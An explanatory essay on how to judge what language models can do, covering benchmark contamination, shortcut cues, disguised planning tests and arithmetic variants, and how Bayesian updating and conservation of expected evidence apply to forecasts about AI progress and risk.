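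When GPT-4 passed all fifteen of Alexander's prompts, some readers suspected that the prompts had been in its training data. A defender of GPT-4 agreed that deliberate training on the prompts would work, but doubted that the critics' web pages alone would be enough. The defender argued that if GPT-4 could give a sensible answer after training on a page that called another answer stupid, it would be doing more than stitching together existing text, which is how Marcus describes these models. A sceptic replied that even one exact copy of a question might help, and proposed testing varied questions of the same kind, but nobody tested enough of them to settle the matter.

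The test itself may contain a shortcut. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's unconscious movements. It describes how two researchers, Niven and Kao, tested BERT on short arguments. Each question gave a claim, a reason and two further statements, and the model had to choose the statement that made the argument valid. BERT got 77% right, where guessing gives 50%. But it still got 71% right when it saw only the two statements, because words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct one. When Niven and Kao rewrote the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to chance, and they declared the 77% result meaningless.

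A changed version of the test can separate these explanations:

| How the model passed | Useful change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| It remembered the answers | New questions of the same kind | The score falls |
| The developer trained it on close copies | The same problem in a very different form | Close copies succeed, other forms fail |
| The test contained a cue | Hide the information the task needs, or remove the cue | The score stays high without the information and falls without the cue |
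| It has the ability | Any of these, except hiding information | Little change, provided that the new version is no harder |

The condition in the last row causes most of the disagreement about the two best-known tests of this kind.

### The same blocks under other names

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University included it in PlanBench, a 2022 benchmark, along with a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so that "pickup" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises in 1998 to check that the programs in a planning competition worked on any problem. Renaming doesn't affect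 a program of that kind, and the group argued that it shouldn't affect a model that reasons either.

The table shows how many of 600 problems each model solved. The results come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), except GPT-4's score with random strings, which comes from *PlanBench* (2022).

| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
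|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one solved example | 206 (34%) | 26 (4%) | 12 (2%) |
| GPT-4, without an example | 210 (35%) | 1 (0.2%) | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without an example | 376 (63%) | 5 (0.8%) | Not reported |
| o1-preview, without an example | 587 (98%) | 317 (53%) | 224 (37%) |

People would also make more mistakes if they had to "feast" one object from another, so a lower score on the disguised problems does not prove that the solver can't plan. But Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the key for translating the strange words back into ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10%. Language models translate well, so a model that could plan in the ordinary words should have gained much more from the key. This is good evidence that GPT-4's 35% depended heavily on familiar wording.

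The results for o1-preview are different. A correct plan of many steps is almost impossible to guess, and the group had newly generated the random strings, so the model could not have memorised those questions. It could evidently plan, but not reliably. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap in a second planning domain, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones. It solved only 24% of ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the group changed 100 problems so that they had no solution, o1-preview correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and gave an impossible plan for 54.

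*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 much harder problems, generated for the study across eight domains. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench uses at most five. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| Model | Ordinary words | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
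| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234, with half an hour for each problem.

Replacing a problem's words with random strings does not always hide what the problem is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and it may have seen similar problems in training. In those four domains, it solved 104 problems in ordinary words and 97 in disguise. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved 141 and 134. The drop was seven problems in each group, so recognition does not explain why it did so well on the disguised problems. Those problems also required much more reasoning, which sometimes reached the limit of about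 65,000 tokens, so the limit may account for part of the drop.

Recent results on the original Mystery Blocksworld are less clear. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without a planning program, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 only 33%. The weaker GPT-5-mini averaged 77% over four PlanBench tasks, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4, which suggests that GPT-5.4's settings caused its low scores. A language model also graded the plans by comparing each one with a reference answer, and when it regraded the same GPT-5.4 answers, the score varied by six percentage points. The plans that Corrêa and colleagues checked with a program are much better evidence. They refute the claim that language models cannot plan without familiar words, at least for problems with complete and exact rules.

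### Changed school sums

GSM8K is a benchmark of school math word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

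They also pointed out that scores varied between the 50 sets of new problems, by more than 12 percentage points for one model, and wrote that the scores of a pupil who understood mathematics would not vary so much. Chance can explain variation of this size, but not the lower average. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points.

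*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison for 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for some questions being harder than others, and found a statistically significant difference for only eight. It also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought that the range did not increase significantly. After accounting for the larger numbers, the difference remained significant for four of the eight models.

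Those eight models failed for different reasons. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had no significant trouble with the new versions when it could write a program instead of doing the sums itself, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the failures of two others than patterns learned from the training data.

This is a strong criticism of a general conclusion about language models, but it does not show that the effect was imaginary. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant difference, when chance would produce about one, and the differences in the other models may still be real. Długosz and colleagues tested only freely downloadable models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the best models of 2026.

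They also left out the most striking part of *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell for every model, by up to 65%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the detail did not generally help.

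Larger numbers cannot explain a drop that size. But school problems rarely include irrelevant information, so a model may have learned to use every number in a problem. That is a serious fault in a model used to read real documents, but it does not show that the model cannot reason about the numbers that matter.

### Moving goalposts

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat any human player would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not play draughts.

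Winograd schemas were a more careful attempt to find a task that requires understanding. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011, and later developed it with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They wanted questions that word statistics could not answer, and thought a machine that answered a series of them correctly would very probably be thinking.

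By 2019 several language models scored above 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but some of the schemas contained cues to the answer. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, the cue is that "predators" often appears with "lions" in other texts. Success on the schemas also did not mean that models had general common sense, since GPT-3, a later model, still failed many of the questions that Marcus and Davis asked.

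It was reasonable to conclude from these cases that the tests were poor. Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to believe chess required thought but now realised it didn't. Anyone could check his reason, because Deep Blue's method was public. Niven and Kao had even stronger evidence, because they identified the cue BERT was using and showed that BERT failed without it.

A critic who finds fault with a test is rescuing a claim only if the critic identifies the flaw after a model passes, nobody can check it, and it leads to no prediction about the next model. Marcus wrote in 2022 that his goalposts had not moved since his 2019 book with Davis. That seems fair, but a standard as broad as "understanding the physical and psychological world" hardly ever needs to change.

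Valmeekam and colleagues, who created PlanBench, called o1's results "a quantum improvement", tested it on longer and unsolvable problems, and published the failures they found. They also began to stress cost and guarantees of correctness. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while a conventional planner solved every problem in about a quarter of a second each. The cost is a good reason not to use o1 for this work, but it isn't evidence that o1 can't plan.

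They also placed o1 in a new category, the "Large Reasoning Model", which let them say in their title that language models still can't plan. They guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with further training. Anyone who had used the old claim to forecast what OpenAI's next models could do would have been wrong.

Optimists can protect their claims in the same way. If someone takes a high exam score as proof of "PhD-level intelligence" and then blames every later mistake on the prompt, no observation could count against the claim.

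Alexander also gave a reply that doesn't depend on whether models understand anything. He imagined alien archaeologists who discover that a future GPT killed everyone on Earth, and who conclude that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great. Their theory might be correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict what the system would do.

### Jagged ability

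Mitchell makes the best recent case that success at a task reveals little about ability. We can safely assume that a person who solves advanced mathematics problems can also do school sums. She argues that this doesn't hold for AI, whose abilities are "jagged": a model may excel at one problem and fail at another that looks similar or easier. She also warns of contamination, sensitivity to wording, and right answers reached for the wrong reasons. For example, a network that classified skin lesions very accurately had partly relied on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors often included one when photographing malignant lesions. She adds that people who write exams for humans assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

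Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that these unhumanlike failures "have not gone away" as the systems progressed. Her main example is the kiwi problem, which she dates to 2025, the year the *GSM-Symbolic* paper appeared at a conference. But the models in that paper are from 2024 or earlier, and she gives no result for a newer one.

The strongest reply is that researchers can measure this kind of fragility, and that it has shrunk quickly in planning. When the words in the planning problems were disguised, GPT-4.1 lost all of its performance, GPT-5 lost about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about a twentieth. If newer models were only better at recalling familiar problems, the loss should have remained large. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that the improvement is not just better recall.

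This reply does not answer all of Mitchell's case. Users can't predict from a smaller average loss which task a model will fail next, and GPT-5.2's trouble with counting the ones in 11000 would have been hard to predict from its other abilities. She is also right that most jobs are more than a collection of separate tasks, so a model that passes a test of each task may still be unable to do the job. Her evidence supports caution about what a model can do beyond the tests it has passed, but it doesn't support a forecast that later models will keep failing the tasks that current models fail.

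## How should credence change when a new model succeeds or fails?

Suppose the company tries a new model on the payroll program that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to rewrite. The manager thinks the earlier attempt failed because language models lose track of large programs. The new result should change the manager's credence in three claims by very different amounts: that this model can do the task, that the proposed limit is real, and that AI will take over programming in general. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

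| Belief | Before the attempt | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can rewrite this program | At least 54% | Nearly 100% | Lower, depending on how thorough the test was |
| Language models lose track of large programs | 60% | 33% | 91% |
| AI will do most programming within ten years | 40% | 44% | 35% |

A success settles whether the model can do the task, if someone has checked the work. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will do most programming, because a model might well rewrite one program either way. The last row uses a 60% chance of success if AI will do most programming within ten years and a 50% chance if it won't.

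### Bayes' rule

The figures come from Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the limit is real and E the result of the test, and write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The probability that both are true is the same whichever one starts from:

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H).

Dividing by P(E) gives the rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

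The manager's credence that the limit is real is 0.6. Even if it is real, the new model has a 0.3 chance of success, because a harness might split the program into small pieces or the company's tests might miss some faults. If the limit is not real, the chance is 0.9. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. A success lowers the manager's credence to 0.18/0.54, or 0.33, and a failure raises it to 0.42/0.46, or 0.91.

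The calculation is easier with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a success the ratio is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, so the manager's odds go from 3:2 to 1:2. For a failure it is 0.7/0.1, or 7. A programmer who started with a credence of 0.2 in the limit can agree with the manager about the strength of the evidence and still reach different credences, 0.08 after a success and 0.64 after a failure.

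Contamination makes a success less informative. Suppose the tests have leaked into the training data, and half of the attempts that would have failed now succeed. The chance of success rises to 0.65 if the limit is real and 0.95 if it is not, so a success lowers the manager's credence only to 0.51. A failure still raises it to 0.91, as it would on a clean test, because contamination halves the chance of failure under both hypotheses and leaves the ratio between them at 7. This gives critics another good reason to treat failures on an old public benchmark as stronger evidence than successes.

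### Conservation of expected evidence

The manager's two possible new credences, weighted by how likely each is, average 0.54 × 0.33 + 0.46 × 0.91, or about 0.6, which is the manager's current credence. This weighted average always equals the credence held before the test. By Bayes' rule, P(E) × P(H | E) is the probability that H and E are both true, and the matching term for failure is the probability that H is true and E is not. These two cases cover every way H can be true, so their probabilities add up to P(H).

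Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the result its usual name among AI forecasters. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, since witches try to look virtuous. If one of these is evidence of guilt, the other must be evidence of innocence.

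The same test identifies bad arguments from both sceptics and optimists about AI. If a failure on the payroll program would raise someone's credence in the limit, a success has to lower it, even if only slightly. A sceptic who would dismiss any success as memorisation is treating success as equally likely with or without the limit. Failure is then also equally likely either way, so it cannot support the limit. Likewise, an optimist who would blame any failure on the prompt cannot count a success as evidence against the limit.

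Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) restate the result in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* as the claim that merely imagining what a future test might show should not change a belief. If it does, the person had left something out when forming the belief. They also prove a kind of converse, that only Bayes' rule keeps the average of the possible later beliefs equal to the current one in every situation. Their proof assumes the rule for events such as "the first five attempts succeeded", so it would not convince someone who rejected Bayes' rule altogether.

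### Successes that everyone expected

An event that someone confidently expected should barely change their mind. If a person assigned probability *q* to a success, Bayes' rule multiplies their credence in any hypothesis H by P(success | H)/*q* when the success occurs. Since P(success | H) cannot exceed 1, the success can multiply that credence by at most 1/*q*.

A success expected at 90% can multiply a credence by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a credence of 20% can rise to 22% at most. The same limit applies to the opposite hypothesis, so the credence cannot fall below 11%. In general, a result expected with probability *q* cannot move any credence by more than 1 − *q*, which here is ten percentage points. A failure had only a 10% chance, so it could multiply a credence by up to ten. Its effect may still be small, because the failure may have an ordinary cause that is equally likely under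 every hypothesis.

Metodiev and colleagues work through an example in which an analyst considers two hypotheses equally likely: that the success rate is exactly one half, or that it could be anything from 0 to 1. Five successes in a row have a probability of 1/32 under the first hypothesis and 1/6 under the second, so the analyst's credence in the second rises from 50% to 84%. The analyst then gives a sixth success a probability of 80%. A sixth success would raise the credence by only 6 points, to 90%, while a failure would lower it by 24 points, to 60%.

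Scott Alexander (2024), in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, applies similar reasoning to news. He imagines someone who thinks the chance that a laboratory leak will cause a pandemic is either 33% or 10% per decade, and considers the two equally likely. Such a pandemic should raise that person's forecast for the next decade from about 21% to 27.5%, and a decade without one should lower it to 20%. Someone who would want stricter laboratory safety at 27.5% should probably also want it at 20%.

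This is good advice for anyone who had a well-supported estimate, but the change is small only because the two rates are fairly close. If they were 50% and 1%, a single leak would raise the forecast from about 26% to 49%. People who have little idea whether a new training method will work should likewise update a lot on its first clear result. Alexander allows for large updates when an event reveals a flaw in someone's picture of the world, or when they had thought the event almost impossible.

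The bound also limits how often a person should expect to go back and forth. Someone at 20% should see at most a 2/3 chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% should see at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is therefore below half a percent. A person whose confidence in AI rises after every launch and falls after every list of silly mistakes is almost certainly overreacting to both.

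### Repeated failure

If several model generations fail at a task, the limit is more likely to be lasting. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a limit is short-lived and a 30% chance that it is lasting. Each new generation has a 50% chance of overcoming a short-lived limit, but only a 5% chance of overcoming a lasting one. The chance that the next generation succeeds is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 37%.

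The probability of two failures in a row is 0.5² = 0.25 if the limit is short-lived and 0.95² = 0.90 if it is lasting. The credence in a lasting limit rises to 0.3 × 0.90/(0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 61%, and the forecast probability that the next generation succeeds falls to 23%.

| Failures in a row | Credence that the limit is lasting | Chance that the next generation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
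| 0 | 30% | 37% |
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 61% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 16% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |

A sceptic can fairly say that two failures have doubled the case for a lasting limit. But there is still a 43% chance that at least one of the next three generations will succeed. If generations arrive quickly, "the next model will probably fail" and "models will probably do this within a few years" can be almost equally reasonable.

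The result depends heavily on what "lasting" means. If each generation has a 20% chance of overcoming a lasting limit, instead of 5%, two failures lower the forecast only from 41% to 34%. The causes of failure discussed earlier can help in choosing this percentage. It should be lower for a limit that comes from slow and expensive feedback than for one that comes from errors adding up over many steps.

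The table assumes that each failure is independent evidence, but a faulty test would make every generation of models fail. The forecaster should treat a faulty test as a separate hypothesis. Suppose it starts with a credence of 20%, and the other 80% is divided in the same proportions as before. Two failures then raise the credence in a faulty test to 36%, close to the 39% for a lasting limit. At that point, checking the test would be more useful than waiting for a third model.

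If the third generation succeeds, the credence that the limit was lasting falls from 61% to 13%. The task no longer needs a forecast, but the lower credence is useful for forecasting other tasks on which models seem to fail for the same reason.

### Who reported the result, and why

The evidence E in Bayes' rule has to be everything the person learned, including how the result reached them. Abram Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that when people don't see a piece of evidence, they often see nothing at all rather than evidence for the other side. Someone who reads a critic's post about a model's failure has learned that a person looking for failures found one.

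Suppose a critic who spends a day on a new model has a 99% chance of finding an embarrassing failure if a supposed limit is real, and a 90% chance if it isn't. If a manager is 60% confident that the limit is real, a post describing such a failure should raise that confidence only to 62%. If the critic instead reports finding nothing, it should drop to 13%. Critics seldom publish such reports, so their readers mostly see the weak evidence. Similarly, developers who show only their best demonstrations give readers only weak evidence against the limit.

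Demski once responded to this by mistakenly ignoring everything partisans said except mathematical proofs. He now recommends estimating how strong a case a partisan could be expected to make, then updating on whether the actual case is stronger or weaker. Ignoring partisans would be especially mistaken when they report a success, because one verified success is still evidence even if the developer left out a thousand failures.

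### Carlsmith's essay

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these rules to the fear that AI systems with harmful goals could destroy humanity. He had noticed that many people became much more worried after trying GPT-4, which made sense if GPT-4 had surprised them. But it is already clear that models will keep improving, so people who expect this should not need to see each new model before they worry.

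Someone might be 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence in catastrophe today should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

This person can predict that they will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that their credence will rise. But the rise would be 8 points, from 42% to 50%, while the less likely fall would be 32 points, from 42% to 10%, so the average change is zero. Conservation of expected evidence means only that people should not be able to predict a change on average. They can still predict the direction in which they will probably change their mind, although people often think the principle rules this out.

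Carlsmith worries about the mistake of not believing one's own conditional forecasts. Before GPT-6 arrives, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at only 20% even if GPT-6 is scary smart, which gives 18% overall. Then GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, and they jump to 50%. Their beliefs would also let someone take money from them. In advance, they would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. When the sale goes ahead, they receive $30 for a ticket they now think is worth $50.

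Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. These estimates imply about 92% confidence of avoiding catastrophe if such systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, he expected to be far more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his catastrophe estimate, though by the 1/*q* bound he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely.

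He attributes this to people accepting a forecast in the abstract without their intuitions taking it in. His example is a 2023 paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months before that such simulations were coming and he had not doubted it.

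Another explanation is that the new model did provide information, because "scary smart" covers many possible models. If the 80% is split equally between a model that would justify a credence of 40% and a much stronger one that would justify 60%, the overall figure is still 42%. A rise to 60% is then rational if the stronger model arrives, even though the person expected GPT-6 to be scary smart. The *q* in the 1/*q* bound is the probability of what they actually saw, which was 40%, rather than the 80% probability of the broad category. Anyone whose views shift after a launch can therefore ask what exactly was better or worse than they expected. If they cannot name anything, their earlier estimate was probably careless.

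Strong feelings at the time are not always a better guide than calm reasoning beforehand. Carlsmith gives the example of a nervous passenger who knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane takes off, but who should not raise their estimate in advance for that reason. He tends to trust his future self about AI, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic could reasonably answer that a fluent, humanlike system is especially likely to mislead intuition.

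He also warns against using the rules to defend an old number. Someone who once put the risk at one in five million, and now thinks it is 20%, has raised their estimate by a factor of a million. Their old beliefs implied a less than one-in-a-million chance of ever doing so. They should conclude that the old number was wrong rather than keep the new one low to match it.

### Against updating all the way

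*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that it is often bad advice to tell people whose beliefs keep moving in one direction to jump straight to where the trend is heading. If a person expects either an AI catastrophe or, at some unknown time, a solution that prevents it, each month without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely, while a convincing solution would immediately make it much less likely. It is therefore rational for the person's credence in catastrophe to rise slowly, and jumping to certainty would ignore the chance that a solution will appear.

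A forecast with a deadline should fall gradually as time passes without a success. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some model will rewrite the payroll program within 16 months, and the chance of success is the same in each month until it happens. After a month without success, the forecast should be 58%. After eight months it should be 37%, and after a year 20%. At the start, the 6% chance that a success in the first month will raise the forecast to 100% balances the 94% chance that it will fall to 58%. A forecaster who expects this decline and drops to zero in the first week will be wrong 60% of the time.

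Demski considers a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each case that fits the law makes them slightly more confident, but a single counterexample refutes it. A sceptic who is 90% sure that language models will never manage a task should therefore expect to grow more confident as models keep failing. This is rational, but the first success would still prove the sceptic wrong.

Someone can even expect to become more confident in something that is probably false. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of death is 8%. They should be 80% confident that they will pass the first mile without seeing the sign and raise that figure to 10%.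 Similarly, someone who thinks very advanced AI is likely, but probably safe, can expect to become more worried. But the increase in the example is only two percentage points, so it does not justify a jump to 50%.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* makes one exception. If a person rejects a conclusion only because of one obstacle, and someone shows that the obstacle does not exist, the person should change their mind at once. For example, if the manager's only objection to using AI on old programs was that models lost track of them, and a model then reliably keeps track of several, it would be stubborn to give up the objection gradually.

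A commenter on the post adds that a steady trend in someone's credence may mean they have already updated too far. If ten acquaintances say they now expect rapid progress, but all of them read the same article, their statements are roughly one piece of evidence. Anyone who updated separately on each should lower their credence in rapid progress, not raise it further. Ten news stories about one benchmark result can lead to the same overcounting.

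### When other people seem slow to learn

*Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in American Economic Review: Insights, proves that under common conditions a rational person should expect new information to move other people's opinions closer to their own current one. In the payroll test, suppose a sceptic has 90% credence in the limit, an optimist has 30%, and both accept the success rates of 0.3 and 0.9. The sceptic expects the test to raise the optimist's credence to 53% on average, while the optimist expects it to lower the sceptic's to 82%. Both expectations are rational, even though the two people cannot both be right about which way the other will move.

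The crowd moving towards someone's forecast is weak evidence that the person is a better forecaster. Suppose a crowd gives each of ten possible successes a 90% chance, one person gives each 99%, and nine happen. The crowd moves towards that person nine times. But the person's average log loss is 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the crowd, because the one miss raises their loss relative to the crowd's by more than the nine successes lower it.

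Hindsight adds to the impression that others were slow to update. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes a case in which two hypotheses start at 50% each. The expected credence in a hypothesis after seeing the data is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. These average to the starting credence of 50%, as they must. But someone who looks back knowing the truth will see that beliefs tended to move towards it, and may wonder why people did not start there.

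Forecasters who learn rationally can still keep making errors in the same direction. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) studies professional forecasts of interest rates and US economic growth, which are biased and have predictable errors. It shows that forecasters who follow Bayes' rule can produce these patterns when the features of the economy they are trying to learn are hard to detect. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because that rule averages over the forecaster's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the errors can go in the same direction for years. In slides from 2022, Farmer and colleagues also note that a pattern that is easy to see afterwards may have been much harder to find at the time.

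The same defence works for people who underestimated the benchmark scores of 2022, because they had few earlier results to learn from. It weakens each year, because benchmark forecasts resolve quickly and several misses in the same direction are evidence about the forecaster's method.

### Deciding in advance

One way to avoid these mistakes is to write down, before a model comes out, how much each result would change one's mind. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023), a reply to Carlsmith, does this for events up to the end of 2024. For example, its author expected Google's Gemini to perform about as well as GPT-4. A much better Gemini would have made the author slightly more confident that very advanced AI was near, and a much worse one slightly less. The author would also have taken AI agents still being as poor at the end of 2024 as in 2023 as only slight evidence of slower progress,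 because the author's concerns did not depend on good agents arriving so soon.

Most of the entries use words such as "slight" and "moderate", which makes it hard to check that the possible changes balance. For the payroll test, the manager would need only the starting credence, the chance of success if the limit is real, and the chance of success if it isn't. They should write down the two chances before seeing the result, because anyone who already knows that the model succeeded can easily persuade themselves that it was always going to succeed.

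The list's author worried that deciding in advance how to update might make it harder to respond properly to unforeseen details. Arguments can also change a forecast without any new event. The author had predicted growing concern about AI's role in biological attacks, and a commenter replied with a paper arguing that the main obstacle to such attacks is not a lack of the knowledge a language model could supply. The author then became much less certain that language models add to the danger, a change that the list did not cover.
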